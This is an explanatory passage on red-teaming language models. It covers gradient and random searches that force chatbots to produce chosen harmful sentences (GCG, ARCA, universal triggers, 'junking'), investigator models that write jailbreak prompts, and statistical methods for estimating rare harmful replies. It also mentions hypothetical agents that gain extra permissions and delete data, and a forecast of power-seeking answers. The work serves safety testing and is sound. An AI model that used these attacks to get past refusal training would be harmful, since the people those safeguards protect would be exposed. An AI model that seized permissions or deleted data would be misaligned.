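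Lu and colleagues tested whether the position on the axis affected the model's behavior or only reflected it. They stopped the activations from moving too far from the assistant end, which cut harmful replies to role-play jailbreaks by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on four tests of ability.

### Persona vectors

A persona vector represents one trait in a model's activations, while the Assistant Axis represents the whole character. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes how to make a persona vector automatically from a plain-language description of the trait. Software collects activations when the model shows the trait and when it does not, averages each group, and subtracts the second average from the first. If the averages were (3, 1) for hostile replies and (1, 1) for friendly ones, the vector would be (2, 0), and a developer could watch the first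 number in the model's activations for signs of growing hostility. The same arithmetic applies to real activations, which contain thousands of numbers.

A developer could use such a reading to notice a shift before the chatbot says anything offensive. Adding the vector to the activations, which researchers call steering, pushes the model towards the trait, and subtracting it pushes the model away.

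Bigelow and colleagues studied how steering with vectors of this kind combines with many-shot prompting. They found that steering shifts the log-odds by a constant amount, as if it had changed the prior, and that the examples add their evidence to that. In the worked example where each example adds equal evidence, steering that adds 5 to the log-odds would reduce the number of examples needed for even odds from 28 to 18. Where each further example adds less evidence, the number would fall from 764 to 311. Steering in the other direction would raise both numbers.

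When the researchers steered too hard, the models' yes-or-no answers became no better than chance, and steering had no clear effect on at least one small model, Phi-4-mini. The method also requires access to a model's activations. xAI could read Grok's, but people who study Grok through its posts on X cannot.

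## Searching for a prompt that produces a chosen sentence

In the cases so far, people wrote some text and then saw what the chatbot said. Researchers can also start with a chosen sentence and have a computer search for an input that makes the model produce it. Safety researchers do this to find failures before the public does, and an attacker could do it to embarrass a company. Some of the inputs found this way are plain requests that ordinary users might type, while others are gibberish that they almost certainly wouldn't.

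### The objective and the search

Call the target phrase y, with tokens y₁ to yₘ, and call the input x. The chain rule gives the log-probability of the phrase as a sum over its tokens. The search tries to find the input with the lowest loss, which is that sum with its sign reversed:

L(x) = −[log P(y₁ | x) + log P(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log P(yₘ | x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)]

A loss of zero would mean the model was certain to begin its reply with the phrase. Calculated with natural logarithms, the loss for the invented phrase from the first section is 7.9 in its neutral context and 1.5 in its loaded one.

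As with many-shot jailbreaking, the loss shows progress long before the phrase appears in replies. If a change to the input raises the phrase's probability from one in a billion to one in a million, the loss falls from 20.7 to 13.8, so the software can keep the change and build on it.

Finding such a prompt is hard because there are so many possible inputs. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ inputs of 20 tokens, and nearly all of them leave the target sentence extremely improbable. Inputs are also discrete: a prompt can only change by whole tokens, so engineers can't refine it with the tiny numerical adjustments they use to train neural networks.

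Gradients partly solve this problem. The network first turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding, and the gradient shows how a small change in each number would affect the loss. To estimate the effect of swapping one token for another, the software multiplies the difference between their embeddings by the gradient, number by number, and adds up the results. Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, the current token's embedding was (1, 1), and the gradient was (−0.2, 0.05). Swapping in a token whose embedding is (3, 1) should change the loss by 2 × −0.2 = −0.4, which is an improvement. Swapping in one whose embedding is (1, 5) should increase the loss by 4 × 0.05 = 0.2.

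An input of 20 tokens allows about a million single-token swaps, and this calculation can rank them all with little computation. The ranking is rough because the gradient describes only the effect of small changes, and swapping a token is a large one. The software therefore uses the ranking to make a shortlist, runs the model on some of the shortlisted inputs to measure their true loss, keeps the best, and repeats the process.

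### From racist text in general to particular phrases

Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) used a search of this kind in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* to find universal triggers, which are short strings that push a model towards a chosen kind of output whatever text accompanies them. For text generation, they used the 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2 and targeted thirty racist statements they had written.

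The search produced a nonsensical string of six tokens that ended with the name of a racial group. The researchers sampled 100 continuations and found explicitly racist statements in 63% of them. With only the group's name as the prompt, the figure was 2%. The same string produced explicitly racist statements in 58% of continuations from a version of GPT-2 three times the size.

Wallace and colleagues looked for triggers that would make a language model produce text similar in content to their targets. They did not try to force one exact sentence because, they explained, a good language model continues the user's text grammatically, so no trigger could produce the same sentence after every possible text. They did get exact answers from older question-answering systems, which reply by selecting a few words from a passage. To do this, they added a trigger containing the chosen answer to the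 passage. The main system they attacked then picked that answer 32% to 48% of the time, least often for "why" questions and most often for "who" questions. Adding the answer without the surrounding trigger words worked much less often.

In *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023) searched for prompts that produce exact phrases. Their method, ARCA, estimates the effect of swapping one token for another by averaging gradients taken at several random tokens, because an estimate from a single token is less accurate for tokens whose embeddings are far from it. From 1.8 million online comments, they selected those of one to three tokens that at least half of the annotators had called toxic: 68 comments of one token, 332 of two and 592 of three. They then searched for prompts of two to eight tokens that would make GPT-2 or the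 larger GPT-J produce each comment. The prompt and the comment could not share any tokens, so the model could not simply copy the comment from the prompt.

Even on comments of only three tokens, ARCA and the two older methods tested all failed more often than they succeeded. The paper also reports a 58% success rate for ARCA on these comments with GPT-2, but that figure leaves out comments for which no method found a prompt in any run. For some of those, there may be no short prompt that makes the comment the model's most probable continuation.

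Prompts that produce the names of the 100 US senators were easier to find. ARCA found them in 72% of its runs on GPT-2 and 58% on GPT-J. When the prompts could contain only lowercase tokens, those rates fell to 55% and 41%.

### The harmful-strings test

GPT-2 and GPT-J had no refusal training, but *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested attacks on chatbots. Its test set, AdvBench, contains 500 "harmful strings", such as threats and false claims, with an average length of 16 tokens. An attack on one of these strings succeeds only if the model outputs it exactly. AdvBench also contains 500 "harmful behaviors", which are requests that a chatbot should refuse. An attack using one of these requests succeeds if the model makes any reasonable attempt to comply, whatever the wording.

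The researchers still needed a target phrase for the requests, so they searched for a suffix that would make the model begin by agreeing and restating the request, as in "Sure, here is how to…". They pointed out that targeting only "Sure" would have been risky because the search might find a suffix containing an instruction to forget the request and tell a joke instead.

In each round, the search method Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) lists the 256 most promising replacements for each of 20 positions in the prompt, tests 512 of these swaps chosen at random, and keeps the best. Over 500 rounds, it tests about a quarter of a million inputs for one target. An older method, AutoPrompt, works nearly the same way but tests replacements at only one position per round.

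The researchers ran the methods on the first 100 strings and the first 100 requests, attacking each one separately:

| | Vicuna-7B, exact string | Vicuna-7B, compliance | Llama-2-7B-Chat, exact string | Llama-2-7B-Chat, compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPrompt | 25% | 95% | 3% | 45% |
| GCG | 88% | 99% | 57% | 56% |

AutoPrompt is much less successful at producing an exact sentence than at getting a model to comply with a harmful request, but GCG's two success rates on Llama 2 are almost equal. One possible reason for GCG's similar rates is that a prompt seeking compliance still includes the harmful request, which can trigger a refusal, while a prompt seeking an exact string consists only of the 20 searched tokens and contains no request to refuse.

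A prompt can succeed in tests like these even when the target sentence is unlikely. Jones and colleagues counted a success when greedy decoding produced the target, and several later studies did the same. Greedy decoding produces the target whenever each of its tokens is more probable than the alternatives. If each token of a 16-token sentence has a probability of 0.6, greedy decoding produces the sentence every time, but sampling at a temperature of 1 produces it about once in 3,500 replies. A deployed chatbot that samples could therefore avoid the sentence most of the time, even when given a prompt that the test records as a complete success.

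### Targets longer than the prompt

Zou and colleagues needed a copy of the model to compute gradients. Companies don't release their strongest models, so an attacker might search on a downloadable model and hope that the result also works on the commercial one. This worked fairly well for getting models to comply with requests. At least one of the suffixes Zou and colleagues found on smaller models worked on GPT-3.5 for 87% of requests, though on Claude 2 for only 2%. The method does not seem to work for exact sentences. In *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation* (2024), Hayase, Borevkovic and colleagues optimised prompts for the harmful strings on one small model and tried them on another. The success rate was zero in all four pairings.

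They had more success by querying the commercial model during the search. GCG uses gradients only to make its shortlist, so they used a downloadable model, Mistral 7B, for that step. They then chose the winner using probabilities from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct. With 20-token prompts, they got exact matches for 86% of 574 harmful strings, for no more than 20 cents each. In March 2024 OpenAI changed which probabilities its interface reveals, which made the search much more expensive.

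The success rate was 97.9% for targets of up to 20 tokens, but it fell sharply as the target approached and then exceeded the length of the prompt. Hayase and colleagues offered two possible reasons for the drop.

The search began with as many copies of the target as would fit into the prompt, because models tend to continue repetitions. For 161 of the 574 strings, this starting prompt produced the target before the search had changed any tokens. A 20-token prompt can't fit a full copy of a 30-token target, so the search has to start from a fragment.

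The other possible reason is that a short prompt may have too few tokens to specify a long sentence. Some such limit must exist, because each prompt has just one reply under greedy decoding, so the roughly 10⁹⁴ possible 20-token prompts can produce at most that many different replies. There are about 10¹⁸⁸ sequences of 40 tokens, so 20-token prompts can produce almost none of them. But the harmful strings are ordinary English and much more likely than a typical sequence of tokens, so the limit may not matter for them.

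To check that length was the cause, Hayase and colleagues took the 39 failed targets of more than 20 tokens and reran the search with 40-token prompts and twice the budget. It found a prompt for every target, at an average cost of 41 cents. This confirms that the prompts had been too short, but not why, because a longer prompt has both more room for a copy of the target and more tokens for the search to change. In another experiment, the search started from random tokens and succeeded on only two of the first 20 strings in the set, which suggests that the starting point matters a great deal. Trying 40-token prompts with a random start would help to separate the two explanations, but the researchers don't report doing so.

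### A harmful opening with no request

An attacker who appends gibberish to a harmful request still tells the model what to write about. In *On the Hardness of Junking LLMs*, Rando and Vaiter (2026) removed the request and looked for meaningless 100-token strings that would make a model begin its reply with the opening of a harmful answer. They call this "junking".

Their search was deliberately simple and used no gradients. It started from 100 exclamation marks and went through the positions in turn, trying five random tokens at each one and keeping the best if it lowered the loss. The researchers took 50 target openings from AdvBench and allowed 100,000 trial inputs for each. The attack succeeded for 52% of the targets on Gemma 7B, 62% on Llama 2 Chat 7B, 64% on Qwen 2.5 7B and 90% on Mistral 7B.

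Rando and Vaiter point out that a model may write exactly the target opening and then refuse to continue, for example with "I cannot". The loss measures only the opening, so it can be close to zero for a harmless reply. They therefore counted an attack as successful only if a larger model, judging the whole reply, gave it top marks both for harmfulness and for fitting the opening. This is a demanding standard for any one reply, but they applied it to the best reply from anywhere in the search, so the judge had many chances to make a mistake in the attack's favour.

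When a model does continue past the opening, the opening has probably supplied the request that the prompt lacked. An opening such as "Sure, here is a tutorial on…" names its subject, so the search indirectly does what a programmer could do by prefilling the reply.

Rando and Vaiter conclude that junking is harder than attacks that keep the request, because an earlier attack with a similar random search had succeeded on every target with far fewer trials. But that attack also used a carefully designed prompt around the request, so the comparison doesn't show how much the request itself helped.

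The researchers also suggest that the strings are "natural backdoors" that emerged during training, partly because the models assign them extremely low probability. This is weak evidence, because almost any 100 tokens from a random search would be extremely improbable, whether or not training had given them a special role. The researchers present junking as a way to study models, not as a realistic threat, and leave open whether it works on larger commercial systems.

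### Investigator models

Another approach is to train a language model to write the prompts. Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, call this an investigator model. They gave the target model many prompts from real chatbot conversations, recorded its replies, and trained the investigator to predict the prompt from the reply. Next, they had the investigator write several prompts for each target phrase and trained it to write prompts more like those that made the phrase more likely. This training takes a lot of computation, but once it is done, the investigator can write prompts for a new phrase without a separate search.

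The investigator found prompts that made Llama 3.1 8B produce 98.8% of the 574 harmful strings, with 25 attempts at each. The figure had been 2.6% when the investigator was trained only on the reversed conversations.

The published examples explain much of the difference. In the prompts that Li and colleagues print for a threatening sentence, the investigator writes out the whole sentence and tells the model to reply with only that. X users did much the same to Grok in August 2026. The researchers had tried to prevent such requests with further rounds of training that penalised prompts like the earlier ones. For ordinary web text, the later rounds produced other strategies, such as writing a passage that leads naturally into the target, but for the harmful strings they mostly produced stranger requests for repetition, in increasingly garbled English. The 98.8% figure therefore largely measures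 how readily Llama 3.1 8B repeats a harmful sentence on request.

Plain instructions also transfer to other models better than gibberish does. The prompts written for Llama 3.1 8B worked for 75.8% of the strings on the larger Llama 3.3 70B, about 10% on GPT-4o and 11.9% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. An instruction to repeat a sentence has the same meaning for every model, although some models evidently follow it more often.

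The investigator found more varied prompts when the target was a meaning instead of an exact sentence. Li and colleagues gave it 3,600 false answers to common questions and asked for prompts that would lead Llama to support them. The full method succeeded for 85% of them, with 25 attempts at each. One target was the myth that red capes make bulls angry. The investigator wrote a question that a curious person could easily ask, about the sights and sounds matadors use to provoke a bull, and Llama replied that the cape's colour helps stimulate the bull's instinct to charge.

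Another example is less convincing. To elicit the claim that a vampire's bite turns people into vampires, the investigator wrote a dramatic first-person account of being bitten, and Llama's reply went along with the story. The judge counted the reply as a factual error, but many readers would call it fiction.

*Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2025) extends the approach to multi-turn conversations. In *AuditBench* (2026), an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 looks for hidden behaviours that researchers have trained into models. The agent does best with tools that use another model to write varied prompts and then return all the replies.

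Transluce, a non-profit research lab whose staff worked on the 2025 study, has since trained investigators to write realistic prompts for specified behaviours, according to a summary on 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* page. The speaker in *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, a talk about this work, explains that very rare behaviours had been hard to learn from because the investigator almost never received a reward. The team therefore rewarded it with a lower bound on how often the behaviour occurs, which gives partial credit for getting closer.

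### Which prompts real users would write

A search that only minimises the loss takes no account of how likely anyone is to write the prompt. Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues (2026), in *BayesPrompt*, argue that this is why such searches return gibberish. There are far more meaningless strings than meaningful ones, and some of them happen to work extremely well. Bayes' rule brings in the missing factor:

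P(x | y) ∝ P(y | x) × P(x)

The left-hand side is the probability that the prompt was x, given that the phrase y appeared. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The search maximises P(y | x), and P(x) is the probability that someone writes the prompt x.

This table uses invented numbers to compare three prompts for the same offensive sentence.

| | Gibberish string from a search | Request to repeat the sentence | Leading question |
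|---|---|---|---|
| Share of conversations that contain it | 1 in 10⁴⁰ | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Chance that the reply is the sentence | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.0001 |
| Appearances per billion conversations | practically none | 950 | 100 |

The gibberish is nearly as effective as the request to repeat, but it accounts for none of the times the sentence appears. About one appearance in ten comes from the leading question, even though it almost never works, and those are the appearances in which the user did not supply the words. A developer who looked only at the second row would ignore the leading question.

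Nando Tezoh and colleagues built a method that takes both factors into account. It starts with a readable question and repeatedly replaces, inserts or deletes a token or two, tending to keep changes that make the question and the answer more probable together. They tested it on a small Llama model, using answers to trivia questions as targets instead of offensive phrases. GCG's prompts often made the answer more likely than the real question did, but they were hardly readable. Adding a fluency term to GCG and starting from random tokens did not solve this. The new method's prompts were the most fluent of all the methods tested, though they made the answer slightly less likely than the real question did.

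In these methods P(x) comes from a language model, so it measures how much a prompt looks like normal text, which is only a rough guide to what a chatbot's users write. For example, the trolls who baited Grok in July 2025 were not typical writers. People can also copy a prompt they would never have invented. Wallace and colleagues warned that one person could find a universal trigger and distribute it for others to use. If the gibberish string in the table spread online until it appeared in one conversation in a million, it would produce 900 appearances per billion conversations, almost as many as the request to repeat.

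Readable prompts are easier to connect with real events. For example, Grok praised Elon Musk in November 2025 in response to plain questions and forced choices, which look nothing like the output of GCG.

### What a forced sentence reveals

One objection to these results is that a forced sentence reflects the search more than the model. On this view, the sentence is no more the model's opinion than the text that X users had Grok read out from their profiles. Somebody chose the words in advance and then tried up to hundreds of thousands of inputs to get them. Often the prompt contains the sentence, as in many of Hayase and colleagues' cases and in Li and colleagues' examples. Even when it doesn't, a long prompt has ample room to specify a short reply. Rando and Vaiter used 100 searched tokens to obtain an opening of perhaps a dozen.

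Wallace and colleagues argue that a universal trigger exposes something general about a model because it works with many different texts. Their best evidence comes from models that classify whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. Among pairs in which the second sentence did follow from the first, adding the word "nobody" made one of these models label 99.43% as contradictions. In the training data, "nobody" was the word most strongly associated with the "contradiction" label, so the search had found a shortcut that the model learned instead of comparing the sentences.

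GPT-2's racist output is also unlikely to have been copied from the trigger. The trigger had six tokens, while the continuations were much longer, differed from one another and contained racist claims that the trigger did not. *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?* (2023) reports that when researchers replaced the racial group in the trigger with Jews, Muslims or others, GPT-2 produced racist text about the new group. The model had evidently learned a style of racist writing that it could apply to many targets. The effect depended on word order, however, and only six of the 24 possible orders of the trigger's four words produced coherent racist text.

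The objection is therefore strong when the prompt contains the target or is much longer than it, and weaker when a short prompt produces a lot of text that wasn't in the prompt. Readable prompts can also reveal specific problems. Using ARCA, researchers found that GPT-2 completed a short phrase about a Kenyan with an insult about literacy. They picked that example from many, so it does not show how common such insults are. A developer could still investigate by changing the nationality and comparing the completions.

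A failed search is harder to interpret than a successful one, because a better method might have found a prompt. On Llama 2, AutoPrompt found prompts for three of 100 harmful strings, while GCG found prompts for 57 of the same 100. A developer who had only AutoPrompt would have badly overestimated the model's resistance, and a future method may do better than GCG. Jones and colleagues say their work does not solve the problem of proving that a model lacks a given failure.

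## Measuring how likely a rare phrase is

A search can show that some prompt makes a model produce a sentence, but not how often the sentence appears in replies to prompts that people really use. A first step is to measure a realistic prompt's query risk, which is the probability that it yields an objectionable reply. When the query risk is small, a sample of a few replies will nearly always contain no objectionable ones.

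If the query risk is p, each reply is acceptable with probability 1 − p, and n separate replies are all acceptable with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one bad reply is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the probability p that a reply contains the phrase is 0.0001, the chance of seeing the phrase at least once is 0.01% in one reply, 1% in 100 replies and 63% in 10,000. More than a third of testers who each sampled 10,000 replies would not see it.

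The formula also shows how large a risk a clean test can miss. If p is more than about 3/n, n replies will all be clean less than one time in twenty. By that standard, 10,000 clean replies rule out a query risk above 3 in 10,000, while 100 rule out only a risk above 3%. xAI did not say how many replies it sampled when it retested the threads behind Grok's antisemitic posts. Even if thirty replies to a thread were all clean, the thread could still produce a bad reply about one time in ten.

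By the same arithmetic, if 10,000 people send the same prompt in separate chats, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them gets a bad reply. This arithmetic doesn't apply to repeated attempts within one conversation, because each reply changes the context for the next.

### Ten thousand replies to each request

The full results from Angell and colleagues show how much checking only one reply per request can miss for all five of their models. The table gives the share of the 313 requests that got at least one harmful reply.

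| | One greedy reply | 10,000 sampled replies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The 74.0% is the share of requests that drew at least one harmful reply from Llama-3.1-8B in 10,000 tries, so it doesn't mean that the model usually gives harmful answers. One harmful reply in 10,000 is also a rough measurement, compatible with a query risk anywhere from about 3 in a million to 6 in 10,000. The first column uses greedy decoding and the second samples at a temperature of 1, so the two differ in method as well as in number of replies. A single sampled reply to each request would have been a better baseline.

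The number of replies sampled per request can change which model looks safer. Llama-3.1-8B at first gave harmful replies to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but the order reversed after 1,000 replies per request.

A request's result also depends on the judge, and sampling many replies gives the judge many chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 1,000, it would misclassify about 10% of harmless requests after 100 replies and practically all of them after 10,000. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 unmodified harmful requests to Llama 2 7B, 100 times each. A keyword check, which counts any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success, recorded a success for every request, while a language model that assessed whether the reply was specific and convincing recorded a success for half of them. Some of the replies were incoherent or had nothing to do with the request.

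Frequent mistakes of this kind can't explain all of Angell and colleagues' results. For about 257 of the requests, their judge flagged none of Olmo-3-7B's replies, some 2.6 million in total, so it evidently classifies ordinary refusals correctly. Borderline replies are harder to classify. In one published example, Llama's reply contains a warning that making a fake passport is illegal, followed by general steps "for educational purposes". The judge, a small model based on Gemma 2B, gave this reply a score of 0.75, just enough to count as harmful.

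An average success rate isn't enough to predict how often repeated attempts will succeed, because some requests are more likely to succeed than others. Suppose two models each give harmful replies 1% of the time. The first has a 1% chance of complying with any request, while the second always complies with one request in 100 and never with the others. After 100 attempts at each request, the first model will have complied at least once with about 63% of them, and the second with only 1%. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) therefore gives each request its own unknown probability of success per attempt, and uses a distribution of those probabilities to relate success after one attempt to success after many.

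### Importance sampling

Ten thousand replies are expensive to generate, and even they say little about a risk of one in a million. Importance sampling needs fewer replies because it draws them from a different model that gives bad replies more often. It then corrects for the difference by giving each reply a weight:

weight of reply x = P(x | c) ÷ Q(x | c)

A reply's weight is P divided by Q, where P is its probability under the original model and Q is its probability under the altered one. For example, if the original model would write a reply once in a billion tries and the altered model once in 200,000, the reply's weight is 0.0002. Researchers estimate the query risk by adding up the weights of the bad replies and dividing by the total number of replies, good and bad.

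Suppose half of the altered model's replies are bad and their average weight is 0.0002. In a sample of 1,000 replies, about 500 are bad. Their weights add up to 0.1, and dividing by 1,000 gives a query risk of 0.0001. A tester who drew 1,000 replies from the original model would have a 90% chance of seeing no bad replies.

Angell and colleagues steered each model by partly removing a direction in its activations associated with refusing. Steering too hard produces many harmful replies, but they are unlike those the original model would give. To keep the steered model close to the original, the researchers could either blend the two models' probabilities at each token or let the steered model write only the first few tokens before the original took over. After the handover, P and Q are the same for every token, so the rest of the reply doesn't change the weight. Handing over early works because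 whether a model refuses or complies often depends on how its reply opens.

Estimates from 1,000 steered replies per request mostly matched those from 10,000 ordinary ones. Overall, the researchers report needing 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method also worked for sycophancy and for invented facts, which they tested with leading but harmless questions, such as one about the mating habits of a fictitious tree octopus. However, they left out requests for which none of the 10,000 ordinary replies was harmful, so the comparison doesn't test the method on the rarest replies.

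Importance sampling is most likely to go wrong in those cases. Its estimates are correct on average over many repetitions, but a single estimate can be badly off if the steered model rarely produces one kind of bad reply. Suppose that the true risk of 0.0001 comes equally from open insults and polite insinuations. The steered model writes insults half the time but an insinuation only once in 100,000 replies. Each insult then has a weight of 0.0001 and each insinuation a weight of 5. About 99% of samples of 1,000 replies contain no insinuation and give an estimate of 0.00005, half the true value. Nearly all the others contain one, and their estimate is about 50 times too high. The usual result is therefore an underestimate that can't be detected from the sample.

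Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, address this by training the altered model instead of steering it. The training rewards progress towards the rare event and penalises the model for moving too far from the original. The penalty is stronger when the weights become uneven. The method doesn't need examples of the event, which may be nearly impossible to collect, but it needs a related signal. For instance, if the event is an AI agent gaining extra permissions and deleting important data, the signal could be how likely the agent is to issue a delete command.

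The researchers tested the method on more than 300 events with probabilities as low as one in a billion, using GPT-2 and a 2.6-billion-parameter Gemma 2. They chose events whose probabilities they could establish independently, such as the presence of particular tokens. For token events rarer than one in ten million, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even counting the training. With 128 replies per estimate on GPT-2, 95% of estimates for these events were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true probability, which is precise enough to tell one in a billion from one in a million. But token events are easier to check than insinuations, and the penalty can't recover a kind of reply that the training signal consistently misses.

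*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't need the altered model. The original model writes many replies at once, pausing at intervals. At each pause, software groups the unfinished replies by how likely they seem to turn out badly, then copies some and drops others so that the likelier groups get more continuations. It adjusts the replies' weights so that each group's total weight stays the same.

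Suppose that 1,000 unfinished replies each have a weight of 0.001 and that ten of them look dangerous, giving the dangerous group a total weight of 0.01. If the software expands that group to 500 copies, each copy has a weight of 0.00002. If five of those copies become bad replies, they add 0.0001 to the estimate. Poor grouping makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it. Liu and colleagues also point out that researchers can reuse the same replies if they change their definition of a bad one. Researchers who steer the model may have to start again, because they chose the steering to fit the old definition.

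### The same request in other words

Angell and colleagues' paraphrases of harmful requests also greatly changed the query risk for models other than Llama. For the request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, they estimated that Phi-4 would give a harmful answer to the original wording about once in a million tries. With a paraphrase about how such beliefs can be "most potently spread", the estimate rose to 19% of tries. The same paraphrase raised the estimate for Qwen2.5-7B from 1 in 5,000 to 45%. For a request about how to make someone feel inferior because of their gender, Phi-4's estimated risk was 5 in a trillion with the original wording and 1.5 in a thousand with the riskiest paraphrase.

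The smallest of these numbers are doubtful because the researchers estimated them from about 500 steered replies, and nobody could check a figure like 5 in a trillion by ordinary sampling. If the steered model missed the main way Phi-4 would produce a harmful reply, the true risk of the original wording could be much higher and the effect of rewording much smaller. The estimate of exactly zero for Qwen2.5-7B on the gender request means only that the sample contained no harmful reply with a measurable weight.

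A second test supports the main finding without relying on weights. The researchers took 100 requests, sampled 100 ordinary replies to each original wording and to its riskiest paraphrase, and counted how many requests got at least one harmful reply. With the paraphrases, the count rose from 11 to 61 for Llama-3.1-8B, from 5 to 31 for Phi-4, and from 17 to 64 for Qwen2.5-7B. Because these were new replies, the increases can't come from choosing paraphrases whose estimates were high by chance.

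To estimate the risk of a request rather than one wording of it, a developer should therefore average over the ways people might phrase it. If users chose equally among the original xenophobia question and its 25 paraphrases, the paraphrase with a probability of 0.19 alone would give Phi-4 an average risk of at least 0.7%, nearly 8,000 times the estimate for the original wording. The average is sensitive to the choice of paraphrases, though, and these came from Grok-3, not from users.

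### Forecasting the riskiest query

Developers can test thousands of queries before a release, but users will send billions afterwards, and the most dangerous of these may be much worse than any in the test. If F(τ) is the share of queries with a risk of τ or less, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds τ is:

1 − F(τ)ⁿ

If 1% of queries have a risk above 0.1, a batch of 100 new queries has a 63% chance of containing at least one of them. Angell and colleagues estimated F from 30% of their paraphrases and predicted the worst risks among the other 70% fairly accurately. This was an easy version of the problem because the random split put paraphrases of the same request in both groups. Counting past queries also can't predict a risk higher than any in the test set.

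Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events, to forecast beyond the test set. They found that the highest query risk among n queries, written Q(n), tends to follow a power law:

−log Q(n) = C × n^(−β)

This formula has the same form as the many-shot one, with the number of queries in place of the number of examples. The researchers fit C and β to the ten riskiest queries in a test set and then extend the curve. In this invented example, the first two rows come from testing and the rest from the formula.

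| Number of queries | −log₁₀ of the highest risk | Highest risk |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 1 in a million |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.19 | 6.5% |

Every tenfold increase in queries reduces the value in the middle column by a third. A developer who had stopped at 1,000 queries might have considered the model safe.

Jones and colleagues needed to estimate the risk for each of a very large number of queries, so for most of their work they used a measure that required less computation. For each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, they chose one sentence containing harmful information and computed its probability as a reply to each of 100,000 queries. This takes one pass through the network per query and no sampling. But it measures the probability of an exact phrase, so even the same words in a different order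 don't count.

Researchers used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest risk in sets of 10,000 to 90,000, on two Claude 3 and 3.5 models and the base models behind them. Although 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by much more. Of the forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten. The method underestimated the risk, which is the more dangerous kind of error, 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the queries.

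A smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku came closer to measuring harmful meaning. The researchers sampled 100 to 500 replies to each of 10,000 queries and checked for a revealing keyword anywhere in the reply. The highest risks again roughly followed the power law. Another experiment varied the developer's part of the context, using 100,000 system prompts for assistants with different jobs and personalities. The researchers forecast the highest probability, across these prompts, that Claude 3.5 Sonnet would choose a power-seeking or similar answer to a two-option question. Their forecasts were off by 0.05 on average.

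Jones and colleagues also calculate an aggregate risk, the chance of at least one bad reply when each query gets one reply. This risk can be high even if each query's own risk is low. With 100,000 queries that each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of a bad reply, the aggregate risk is 63%.

All these forecasts depend on future queries resembling the tested ones. Ordinary traffic from June 2025 would have been a poor basis for estimating Grok's risk on 8 July, when people came to X specifically to provoke Grok and xAI's old instructions were back in its context.

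### Random inputs

Some researchers choose inputs at random and estimate how often they lead to a particular output. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) drew inputs from simple distributions, such as "He screamed:" followed by random capital letters and punctuation. They used greedy decoding and estimated how often the next token would be a specific token they had chosen. To get correct values for comparison, they ran three tiny models, with one, two and four layers, on about 4.3 billion inputs from each distribution. They then tested how well each method could estimate probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000 using only 65,536 model runs.

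The best methods applied importance sampling to the inputs. One adapted the GCG search to look for inputs that produce the token, and weighted each input by how often the recipe for generating inputs would yield it. The weighting accounts for how common the successful inputs are, which an ordinary search doesn't measure. The other approach fitted a distribution to the model's activations on ordinary inputs and extrapolated to the rare ones. It was less accurate, but it doesn't require finding any input that produces the token.

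Wu and Hilton give a theoretical example of why that could matter. In it, a model outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, a scrambled code designed so that nobody can work out the input from it. No search could find an input that gives a chosen code, but anyone can estimate the code's probability by treating the output as random. In principle, a developer could estimate the risk of a failure that every search had missed.

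In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) measured the same quantity on the same three models. Their method also works with activations, but it divides the rare event into a series of more likely steps. If one activation in ten passes the first threshold, one in ten of those passes the second, and so on, six steps give a probability of one in a million. They found that the best method depends on which errors matter most. Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens, and Wu and Hilton's extrapolation tended to overestimate. The new method was less biased and often scored best when over- and underestimates counted equally. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, as they might be in a safety audit, Wu and Hilton's extrapolation did better.

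Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, used a similar series of steps on commercial models, without access to their internals. Their software uses a small downloadable model to turn random numbers into 40-token prompts. The event they measured was a reply of at least 20,000 tokens, which wastes computing power but isn't offensive. For OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the software generated 1,000 prompts and kept the 10% that produced the longest replies. It then varied these to make a second set of 1,000, of which about 131 produced replies of at least 20,000 tokens. Multiplying 0.1 by 0.131 gives a probability of about 1.3%. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, which took more steps, the estimate was about 1 in 3,000.

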